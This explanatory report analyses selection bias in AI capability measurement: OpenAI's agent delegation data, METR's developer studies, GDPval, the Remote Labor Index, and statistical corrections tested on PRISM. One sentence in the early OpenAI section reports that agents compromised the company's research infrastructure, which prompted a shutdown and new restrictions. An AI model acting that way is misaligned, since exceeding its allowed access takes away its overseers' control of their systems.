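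Running many agents at once has the opposite effect, because someone with 16 agents loses little by giving one of them a task that will probably fail. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once on their busiest days, and over 10% were running at least 16. These heavy users may also supply a disproportionate share of the tasks, so the results could depend on how well they write requests and which projects they work on.

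Both habits can change as models improve. The average time agents worked per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, and the kinds of tasks probably changed too. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. In November it warned that part of the rise in success might come from changes in what researchers delegate (Infobae and iXBT report the warning).

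If researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the overall success rate may not show the improvement. In this invented example, a company's researchers delegate 100 tasks in March and 100 in October.

| | March tasks | March success | October tasks | October success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 80 | 60% | 40 | 80% |
| Inference code | 20 | 10% | 60 | 30% |
| All tasks | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |

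Agents improve by 20 percentage points on both types of task. In March they complete 48 of 80 monitoring tasks and 2 of 20 programming tasks, and in October they complete 32 of 40 and 18 of 60. The total is 50 out of 100 both times because programming tasks, which are harder, have grown from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths. With the March mix, October's success rate would have been 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

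The mix of delegated tasks can also shift towards easier work. OpenAI classified agents' output by type of research activity and found that in January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates in the November figures. A larger share of this work would raise the overall success rate even if agents had not improved at any type of task.

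Such a shift would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. If agents' success rates had stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 15% on everything else, monitoring would have had to grow from an eighth of the two-to-four-hour tasks to almost half for overall success to rise from 23% to 46%. Better agents more plausibly explain most of the increase, though not necessarily all of it.

Events inside the company also changed the work. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training, then restored it with new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Changes like these can affect which tasks are available and how likely they are to be completed, even if the models stay the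 same.

If companies published monthly success rates for each type of work, outsiders could hold the mix of work constant. This would not correct for selection within a type, since the monitoring tasks people delegate in October may be harder than those they delegated in March. Giving old tasks to new agents would help correct for it. To learn about the tasks that nobody delegates, a company would have to assign some of its work to agents at random.

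### When developers withhold tasks

METR's experiments with software developers show that selection effects can occur even with random assignment. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and its data cover more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one.

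In this second round, the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) said in February that it considered these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

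Withholding such tasks makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment will show no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit.

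An OpenAI researcher would readily delegate the kind of tasks missing from METR's experiment. This preference for giving AI the tasks it seems likely to do well makes AI look better in OpenAI's records, where such tasks are overrepresented, and worse in METR's experiment, where they are underrepresented.

Like withheld tasks, refusals to join probably make the measured speedup too small, since the people who expect most from AI are the least willing to give it up. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the recorded times without AI are too short, which also understates the speedup. METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound on the speedup for these developers, but adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

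The change between the two experiments is even harder to interpret. Developers withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful to them, so the bias probably grew along with the effect METR was trying to measure, and the improvement since early 2025 may be larger than METR measured. But METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers another reason to refuse tedious work. The 10 returning developers were those still willing to take part on these terms. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup.

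METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks itself. Choosing the tasks would stop developers from withholding them, but someone would again have to decide which tasks represent a developer's work. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. METR expects this to reduce selection among tasks but worsen selection among people, since a developer who won't do half of their work without AI is unlikely to join a study that might require them to do all of it without AI.

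## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which sample tasks from paid work

Tasks that represent people's work can be drawn from a list of that work, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. A telephone directory can serve as the frame for a survey of a town. Residents without a listed number can't be selected, so the survey gives no information about them, however carefully the pollster draws the names.

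The usual sampling frame for American jobs is O\*NET, the government catalogue onto which Wang and colleagues mapped existing benchmarks. According to *Working with AI* (2025), it divides about 1,000 occupations into about 19,000 tasks, and links the tasks to 332 "intermediate" work activities and 41 general ones that many occupations share. Researchers studying AI rarely use the whole list. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept mainly the tasks that people do on a computer more than once a month, in occupations that rely on computers. This left 2,131 of 18,796 tasks and 287 of 923 occupations.

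Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 start from a sampling frame. OpenAI built GDPval from O\*NET and federal wage data. The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the job categories of Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks in GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and together make up about 76% of it. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. GPT-4o classified the tasks, and frequent and important tasks counted for more towards the 60%. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, concierges and registered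 nurses, so some involve a good deal of physical work that GDPval does not test.

People from each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those it accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Each task went through at least three reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with at least 30 for each occupation. The published results use 220 of them, five for each occupation.

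The frame therefore determined the occupations, but the tasks within them were not drawn at random from a record of what lawyers or nurses do. The writers matched their requests to O\*NET tasks to cover a range of work, and experts rated the published tasks' representativeness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. But a task can be typical of its kind even if that kind of work is a small part of the job.

An expert from the same occupation grades each task by ranking two or more unlabelled products, one of which a professional made. This takes over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its product beats or ties with the professional's. The experts could sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same product agreed 71% of the time.

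GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that require proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Each request contains all the context, and the model cannot ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

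Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They removed categories that usually require physical labour, teamwork, contact with the client or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. They also removed categories whose products their web-based viewer could not display, such as desktop software. They excluded most legal work for privacy reasons.

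They then advertised for freelancers in each remaining category and bought samples of past work, paying $41 on average. The 358 freelancers they recruited supplied 550 projects. After further filtering and some additions from other sources, the index has 240 projects in 23 categories. Each includes a brief, any input files and the product a professional delivered. One project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a floor plan and images of a redesigned bathroom.

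Clients paid for most of these projects, which is better evidence of economic value than GDPval's estimates based on the hours a task takes and the occupation's median wage. However, the freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and may have preferred work they were proud of or work without confidential material. Mazeika and colleagues also advertised once per category, so the mix of projects does not reflect how many jobs clients post in each category.

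Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's product as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

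As a better check, two of the researchers judged the results for 50 random projects themselves and found no wrongly rejected work. But a sample of 50 cannot rule out that evaluators wrongly reject up to 5.8% of all the products they judge. At 5.8%, a measured acceptance rate of 2.5% would mean that about 8% of the products were acceptable.

### Scores at release and since

The best model at GDPval's release nearly matched professionals, while the best agent on the RLI completed six of 240 projects. The table adds later results from Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

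| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | RLI (automation rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, tested by July 2026 | | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, tested by July 2026 | | 15.8% |

Whether GDPval or the RLI shows faster progress depends on the scale. Between each benchmark's release and GPT-5.5, the best GDPval score rose by 37 percentage points and the RLI score by only 4. But the GDPval score grew by a factor of 1.8 and the RLI score by a factor of 2.5. The odds of success, the scale that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, rose sixfold on GDPval and less than threefold on the RLI.

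The RLI figures are also imprecise. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, sampling error alone means Fable 5's rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%. The first published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Depending on the other 22 projects, the rate on all 240 could have been anywhere from 14.6% to 23.8%.

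Part of the rise on the RLI may come from the set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with a maximum of $30 in the original tests. The published scores for older models come from earlier set-ups, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of better set-ups.

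The centre also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human figure of 3.3%, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in almost the same order as the humans did, but it would have shown a fivefold improvement over time instead of a twofold one.

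### Why the scores differ

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 6% of projects on the RLI. The main reason is probably that they test different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of office documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the RLI focuses more on video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture and games. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check visual or interactive work and correct their mistakes. Of the products they analysed, 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. The agents' few successes included report writing, which is similar to the work GDPval tests.

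The gap seems to depend more on whether a model can operate the software and inspect the result than on how complicated the file types are. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did worst on plain text, winning 14% of comparisons, and won 45% to 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

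Task length probably explains little of the difference in results between the two benchmarks. The median RLI project takes a professional 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the published GDPval tasks, and models' scores on GDPval fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on RLI projects that took people longer. Each of the newest models completed only 15 to 38 projects, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that METR's time horizon, which is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, is a poor summary of how well models do this kind of work.

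The difference in grading standards should narrow the gap between the two benchmarks. A product that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's loses on GDPval, but it can pass on the RLI if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a client would accept it. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 products that had lost on GDPval, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Grading GDPval by whether a client would accept the work would therefore probably raise its scores and widen the gap.

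Partial credit makes a much larger difference. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met the standard expected of an employee. Depending on whether they count partial credit, someone could describe AI as doing about two thirds of this work or none of it.

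Filtering also lowered the RLI scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects and including them "would not provide much information". This makes sense for a benchmark meant to distinguish future models, but it removes some of the work AI does best. Suppose that writing makes up 10% of freelance projects and that models have been able to complete half of it since 2025. The best score when the RLI was released would then have been about 7% instead of 2.5% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%), and Fable 5's would be about 19% instead of 15.8%, so the improvement would be less than threefold instead of sixfold.

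Both teams correctly describe their tasks as "economically valuable". But Mazeika and colleagues' sample doesn't support their broader claim that "most economically valuable remote work currently remains far beyond" the agents' capabilities. GDPval's near-parity result is also limited to self-contained, well-specified computer tasks in 44 occupations. Neither sample covers work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, so a model that scored 100% on both might still be unable to do many of the jobs the tasks come from.

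A high score also doesn't measure how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 produces its work 90 times faster than a professional, who needs 404 minutes on average. But checking the work takes another 109 minutes, and the professional must redo it whenever the model loses the comparison, which happened 61% of the time. The expected total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone. With GPT-5.5's score and the same times for checking and generating, the process would be about 2.3 times faster.

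### Which occupations benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks have no sampling frame, so researchers can only assess their coverage afterwards, by mapping their tasks to a list of occupations. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks neglect management and law, and that architecture and engineering account for 0.7% of examples, although 71% of the work in these fields is digital. Benchmarks also rarely cover personal care, which is mostly low-paid.

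The imbalance extends to the activities within jobs. Two of the 41 general work activities, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks. They represent 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment, respectively, when weighted by how important each activity is in each occupation. Interacting with others, which is part of almost every job, is nearly absent from the benchmarks.

The language model that did the mapping agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 tasks. Errors of this size could noticeably change a small figure, such as the 0.3% for legal work, but they could not explain why computing dominates.

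GDPval covers a comparatively large share of occupational categories, 47.8% in Wang and colleagues' count. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5%, and the programming benchmark SWE-bench covers 13%. The RLI's 21.7% is probably too low, since the count used only nine of its 240 projects. But a single task is enough for a category to count as covered, and the result depends on how narrow the categories are. By OpenAI's count, the 220 published GDPval tasks cover 63% of the 41 general work activities but only 14% of 1,470 specific O\*NET tasks.

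A model can therefore score high on an occupation even when the test covers few of the job's activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists from 114 test items, which cover 2 of the occupation's 10 relevant intermediate activities. For purchasing coordinators, the score is 0.83, with 1 activity of 10 covered. If an economist's ten activities took equal time and the score meant that a model succeeds at 88% of the work in the two tested activities, its success rate for the whole job could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, depending on how it did on the other eight.

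### Weighting by tasks, workers or pay

Even with complete coverage, someone has to decide how much each occupation counts. GDPval has the same number of published tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so each has a weight of 2.3%. But general and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year, while concierges earn $1.8 billion. If occupations were weighted by total pay, these managers would count for 16% of the score and concierges for 0.06%. The ten occupations in real estate and information, which supply 23% of the tasks, would count for about 3%.

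Suppose a model scores 40% in two occupations, general managers and registered nurses, and 85% in every other occupation. Its average is 83% with equal weights but 73% when weighted by each occupation's total pay, because these two occupations earn more than a quarter of all pay. If the two weak occupations were concierges and real estate brokers instead, the equal-weight average would still be 83%, but the pay-weighted average would be 85%.

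Weighting by employment gives a different result from weighting by total wages. Suppose a company has 60 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 40 managers who earn $90,000 each, and a model can do 80% of the clerks' tasks and 30% of the managers'. The model's average is 60% when weighted by employment and 50% when weighted by total wages.

| Weights | Clerks' share | Managers' share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
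| Number of workers | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Equal for each occupation | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Total pay | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Employment weights are better for estimating how much of the average worker's job AI can do, and pay weights are better for estimating what share of the wage bill goes to work AI can do. The choice also affects trends. If the model later improved only at the clerks' tasks, the employment-weighted score would rise one and a half times as fast as the pay-weighted one.

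The RLI's original results show the effect in real data, because Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects each agent completed.

| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Share of total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Weighting by price halves the best score and puts GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4, but it makes the result depend on a few expensive projects. The median price is $200, while the most expensive project cost $22,500, about 16% of the total for all 240 projects. Completing that project would add about 16 points to an agent's price-weighted score and 0.4 points to its automation rate.

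## Correcting a biased sample, and an experiment that tests the methods

Reweighting occupations corrects an imbalance that is easy to see by comparing a benchmark with a list of jobs. Survey statisticians have other methods for samples whose bias is harder to see, and some AI evaluators have begun to use them. The best way to test such a method is to apply it where the true answer is known.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, built one from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 participants talked with 21 models. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, and the participant rated each answer with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated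 model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn, and the participant rated those too. All 68,371 responses therefore have a rating, so anyone can calculate the true average.

### Sampling the responses that users rejected

Kawano, Li and Parker treat the conversations as the traffic of a single AI service. They divide the responses into 63 groups, one for each combination of model and type of conversation, and estimate the average rating in each group from a sample.

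In one experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the samples by drawing responses that participants had chosen at 0.54 times the rate of those they had rejected. Participants rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1. A similar bias can arise at a company where human reviewers see conversations because users complained. The researchers matched the strength of the bias to that of a typical opt-in online panel used in opinion polling, so it may not be typical of AI evaluations.

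The experiment used 100 samples at each of several sizes and analysed them as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference, a method that adds an AI judge's ratings, did not solve the problem.

The other figures imply that a biased sample's average is 3.7 points too low. Participants chose one response from each of 27,172 sets, so chosen responses make up 39.7% of the total but only about 26.3% of a biased sample. The true average is 0.397 × 81.7 + 0.603 × 54.1, or about 65.1, while the biased sample averages about 61.4.

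With random samples, the typical error of a group's plain average was 2.5 points when people rated 10% of the responses and 1.7 points when they rated 20%. The intervals contained the true value 95% of the time at both sizes. If the biased samples had the same random error and a bias of 3.7 points in every group, their intervals would contain the true value about 68% of the time at the smaller size and only 40% at the larger one, because more data narrows the intervals without reducing the bias.

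### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error of any sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between the outcome and an indicator that is 1 for members of the sample and 0 for the rest. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample was chosen, but it does not account for errors in measuring the outcome.

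In the biased PRISM samples, ρ was 0.029 in size when f was 5%. Since √(0.95 / 0.05) is about 4.36, the error is 0.029 × 4.36, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the number of random draws that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The effective sample size of these samples is about 63, although each contains roughly 3,400 ratings. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not help. If the sample covered 10% of the population, the same selection would give a ρ of about 0.042, but the error would still be 0.13 standard deviations and the effective sample size would still be 63.

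A correlation of 0.029 is large compared with the 0.004 or so that is typical in random samples of this population, though it would count as negligible in most research. Random sampling keeps ρ near 1/√N, where N is the size of the population, so even smaller correlations matter in larger populations. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those of 400 people drawn at random.

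Benchmarks cover a tiny fraction of any broad population of tasks. If a benchmark contains 1,000 of 10 million tasks, and a model would succeed at about half of the 10 million, a ρ of only 0.002 would make the model's benchmark score wrong by 10 percentage points. The benchmark would then be about as accurate as a random sample of 25 tasks.

Calculating ρ requires the true average from another source, because the sample contains no information about what was left out. Meng used the election result, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes the same calculation for vaccination surveys, using outside figures for comparison. No election or official count will provide the true average for AI performance on all tasks.

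### Weighting by group or by chance of selection

Post-stratification, which corrected the earlier example of easy-to-grade and hard-to-grade tasks, has this general formula:

estimate = W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂ + …

where W is a group's share of the population and ȳ is the average outcome among its sampled members. It assumes that, within each group, selection is unrelated to the outcome. In the PRISM experiment, grouping responses by whether the participant chose them would remove the bias, because the selection depended on nothing else. Grouping them by model and type of conversation would not, since rejected responses are overrepresented within those groups.

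Inverse-probability weighting gives each sampled item a weight of 1/π, where π is its chance of selection:

estimate = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

A chosen response in PRISM would count 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as much as a rejected one. In a biased sample of 1,000 ratings, the 263 chosen responses would count as 487, which restores their share to 39.8%. Analysts who do not know the chances of selection have to estimate them, usually with a regression that uses an item's recorded characteristics to predict whether it is in the sample. The method then assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among items with the same recorded characteristics, and that every item had some chance of selection.

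Kawano, Li and Parker did not test either kind of weighting on their biased samples. All three also worked on a companion study that tested both, *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026). The team treated 1.5 million Californians' records from a US Census Bureau survey as the whole population, and estimated how many people in each of 281 areas had public health coverage. In each trial they drew a biased sample of about 74,000 people and a random one of about 7,300. Selection into the biased sample depended mainly on income relative to the poverty line. The estimation methods could use age, ethnicity, sex and area, but not this income measure.

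Each cell in the table gives the typical error for an area, in percentage points, followed by how often the 95% intervals contained the true value. The middle column has almost the same ρ and f as the PRISM experiment.

| Method | Raw bias of 3 points | Raw bias of 6 points | Raw bias of 19 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) | 5.7 (95%) |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 3.3 (81%) | 5.4 (44%) | 16.8 (0%) |
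| Post-stratification with a multilevel model | 3.5 (78%) | 5.7 (38%) | 17.7 (0%) |
| Weighting that also uses the outcome | 2.2 (95%) | 2.4 (94%) | 4.0 (77%) |

With a raw bias of 6 points, the two standard corrections are about as accurate as the random sample, which is a tenth the size of the biased one. But the corrections give intervals that are far too narrow, and an analyst could not tell this from the biased sample. The method in the last row does much better because it compares how common public coverage is in the two samples and adjusts the weights accordingly. This method requires a random sample with the same outcome recorded, and Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues note that people often turn to biased data because they lack one.

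Evaluators have used both kinds of weighting within individual AI tests. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark questions in different writing styles. Some rewrites fail, which can leave too many easy questions, so the analysis groups questions by difficulty and weights each group back to its original share. Post-stratification suits this case because the full list of questions is available.

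Weighting was less successful in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which concerns tests of whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. The rate was about 58% among questions the model answered correctly, compared with 50.7% among all questions. Weighting by the number of steps that testers could alter lowered the estimate only to 56.4%, or to 55.5% with a more flexible version, so it removed 23% to 34% of the error. Questions with the same number of these steps can evidently still differ in ways that affect both the answer and the reasoning.

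### Modelling the selection

Weighting cannot correct a bias that comes from the outcome itself, as when a developer hides a score because it is low. The economist James Heckman proposed a method for such cases in 1979, which Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, adapts to machine learning. It uses one equation for whether a result appears and another for the result:

a result appears if a + u > 0

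result = predicted result + e

Here a summarises the recorded reasons for publishing, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded that affects publication and the result. If u and e have a correlation of r, and e has a standard deviation of s, the published results are too high on average by

r × s × λ(a), where λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a)

The functions φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The correction λ shrinks as publication becomes more likely, from 1.53 when 16% of results are published to 0.29 when 84% are.

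In the two-step version, an analyst first uses data on which results appeared to estimate a, then adds λ(a) as a variable when predicting the published results. To do this reliably, the analyst needs an instrument, something that affects whether a result appears but not the result itself.

A conference's page limit might be an instrument. Suppose that researchers report a benchmark in 84% of long papers and 16% of short ones, and that their methods are equally good in both. If the reported scores average 6.2 points higher in the short papers, r × s must be 6.2 / (1.53 − 0.29), or 5. The scores are then about 7.6 points too high in the short papers and 1.4 points too high in the long ones. This correction assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, and without an instrument it would depend entirely on that assumption.

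Howe tested the method on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between u and e, looking at regions where selection had left few observations. The intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time. They did so 64% of the time without a correction, and only 43% of the time when observations were weighted by their exact chances of selection. With Heckman's two-step method, they did so 89% of the time in simulations with an instrument but only 40% of the time in simulations without one. The simulated errors followed the distribution that the method assumes, so real data would probably be harder to correct.

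The PRISM experiment did not test a selection model. Kawano, Li and Parker point out that we cannot use the rated responses to check whether such a model's assumptions are true, because different assumptions about the unrated responses can fit the same data equally well.

### Prediction-powered inference

Human ratings are expensive, while an AI judge can rate everything cheaply. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's ratings over the whole population, then uses the human ratings to correct the judge's errors:

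estimate = average of f over all items + average of (y − f) over the sampled items

In this formula, f is the judge's rating, not the sampled fraction, and y is the human rating. If the judge's ratings average 70 across all responses, and people rate a random sample 5 points lower on average than the judge does, the estimate is 65. When items have different chances of selection, the second average weights each item by 1/π. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, this is the same formula survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

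The judge does not have to be accurate for the method to work, but its errors in the sample must be representative of its errors elsewhere. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) states the usual assumption that the human-labeled items have the same mix of characteristics as the population.

The biased PRISM samples violate this assumption. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, rated all 68,371 responses for about six dollars. But it rated chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, whereas the participants rated them 28 points higher. It therefore overrates rejected responses relative to chosen ones, and the samples contain too many of them. By the same arithmetic as before, the method would reduce the bias only from 3.7 points to about 3.0. A judge that rated chosen responses 28 points higher, as the participants did, would remove the bias.

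With random sampling, the remaining problem is precision. Kawano, Li and Parker took a random 10% of the questions in five benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task. The plain averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Using a small older model's answers as the predictions raised the error to 10.5 points, because the answers were poor predictors and the method relied on them fully. Using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly gave an error of 7.4 points.

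A variant that adjusts how far to rely on the predictions avoided the harm from the older model's answers. Kawano, Li and Parker then smoothed the results, moving each task type's estimate towards the value expected from other task types:

smoothed estimate = g × own estimate + (1 − g) × expected value, where g = v / (v + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the task type's own estimate and v is the variance of the true values around the expected ones. An imprecise estimate has a large d, so it moves further. The typical error fell to 5.9 points with the best predictions and extra smoothing among task types from the same benchmark. Each method's intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

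On random samples of PRISM, smoothing with the judge's ratings and simple facts about each response reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. However, these methods were not designed to correct a biased sample.

### Bounds on what nobody observed

An analyst who does not want to assume anything about the missing results can calculate the average twice, setting them all to the lowest possible value and then to the highest. If a share f of tasks has results and the success rate on them is m, the true rate is between

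f × m and f × m + (1 − f)

The width of this range equals the share of tasks without results. The range can be useful when few results are missing, as with the 22 Remote Labor Index projects that evaluators could not finish for Claude Fable 5. But if only 5% of tasks have results and the success rate on those tasks is 60%, the range is 3% to 98%.

Bounds on a trend are wider still. Suppose that two generations of models attempt the same 80% of tasks, and the success rate on those tasks rises from 40% to 60%. The success rate on all tasks is then between 32% and 52% for the earlier generation and between 48% and 68% for the later one, so the change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 36. If we make the plausible assumption that the later models are no worse on the untested tasks, the overall rate rose by at least 16 points.

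Meng derives similar limits on ρ for yes-or-no outcomes. If half the population would answer yes and the sample contains 1% of the population, ρ must lie between about −0.10 and 0.10. These limits are 20 times the estimated size of ρ in the election survey, so they allow for far more extreme selection than is likely in practice.

A compromise is to calculate how much selection would overturn a conclusion. Yang and Chen did this for hidden model variants and compared their approach to the "file-drawer number" in research reviews, the number of unpublished studies with null results that would cancel out a finding. One could also calculate how large ρ would have to be to explain a measured gain. These calculations show what someone has to assume about selection to accept the result, but not whether the selection occurred.

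The PRISM experiment did not test bounds. Bounds would have contained the true average, but with 95% of the ratings missing, they would have covered nearly the whole rating scale.

### What carries over to capability trends

Random sampling is practical when the target is a fixed set of questions. Running one model on the large benchmark suite HELM can cost over $9,000, and a random subset would give an unbiased estimate of the model's score for much less. Some evaluators instead choose a small set of informative questions and predict the full score from other models' results. Kawano, Li and Parker cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which none of these methods consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the predictions. This is usually true of the newest models, which determine the latest part of a trend.

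Missing scores in a collection of benchmarks are a harder problem, but at least the models and benchmarks are known. Howe applied a selection model, without an instrument, to tables from Papers with Code, a website that gathered published results until 2025. For each field he took the eight most reported datasets and modelled both the scores and whether papers had reported them. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation between u and e went to its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other estimates implied biases in different directions. In the fit for two versions of the ImageNet image-recognition test, the correlation was 0.87, which suggests that researchers tended to report good results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which implies the opposite.

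Howe presents this as a caution and suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Release dates seem less promising because newer datasets are available mainly to newer methods, which tend to be better.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) correct for a different error, which is that the top model on a leaderboard probably owes part of its score to luck. They estimate that luck raised the top scores on 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. Their method treats the tasks as independent draws from one distribution, so it does not address which kinds of task the benchmark builders chose.

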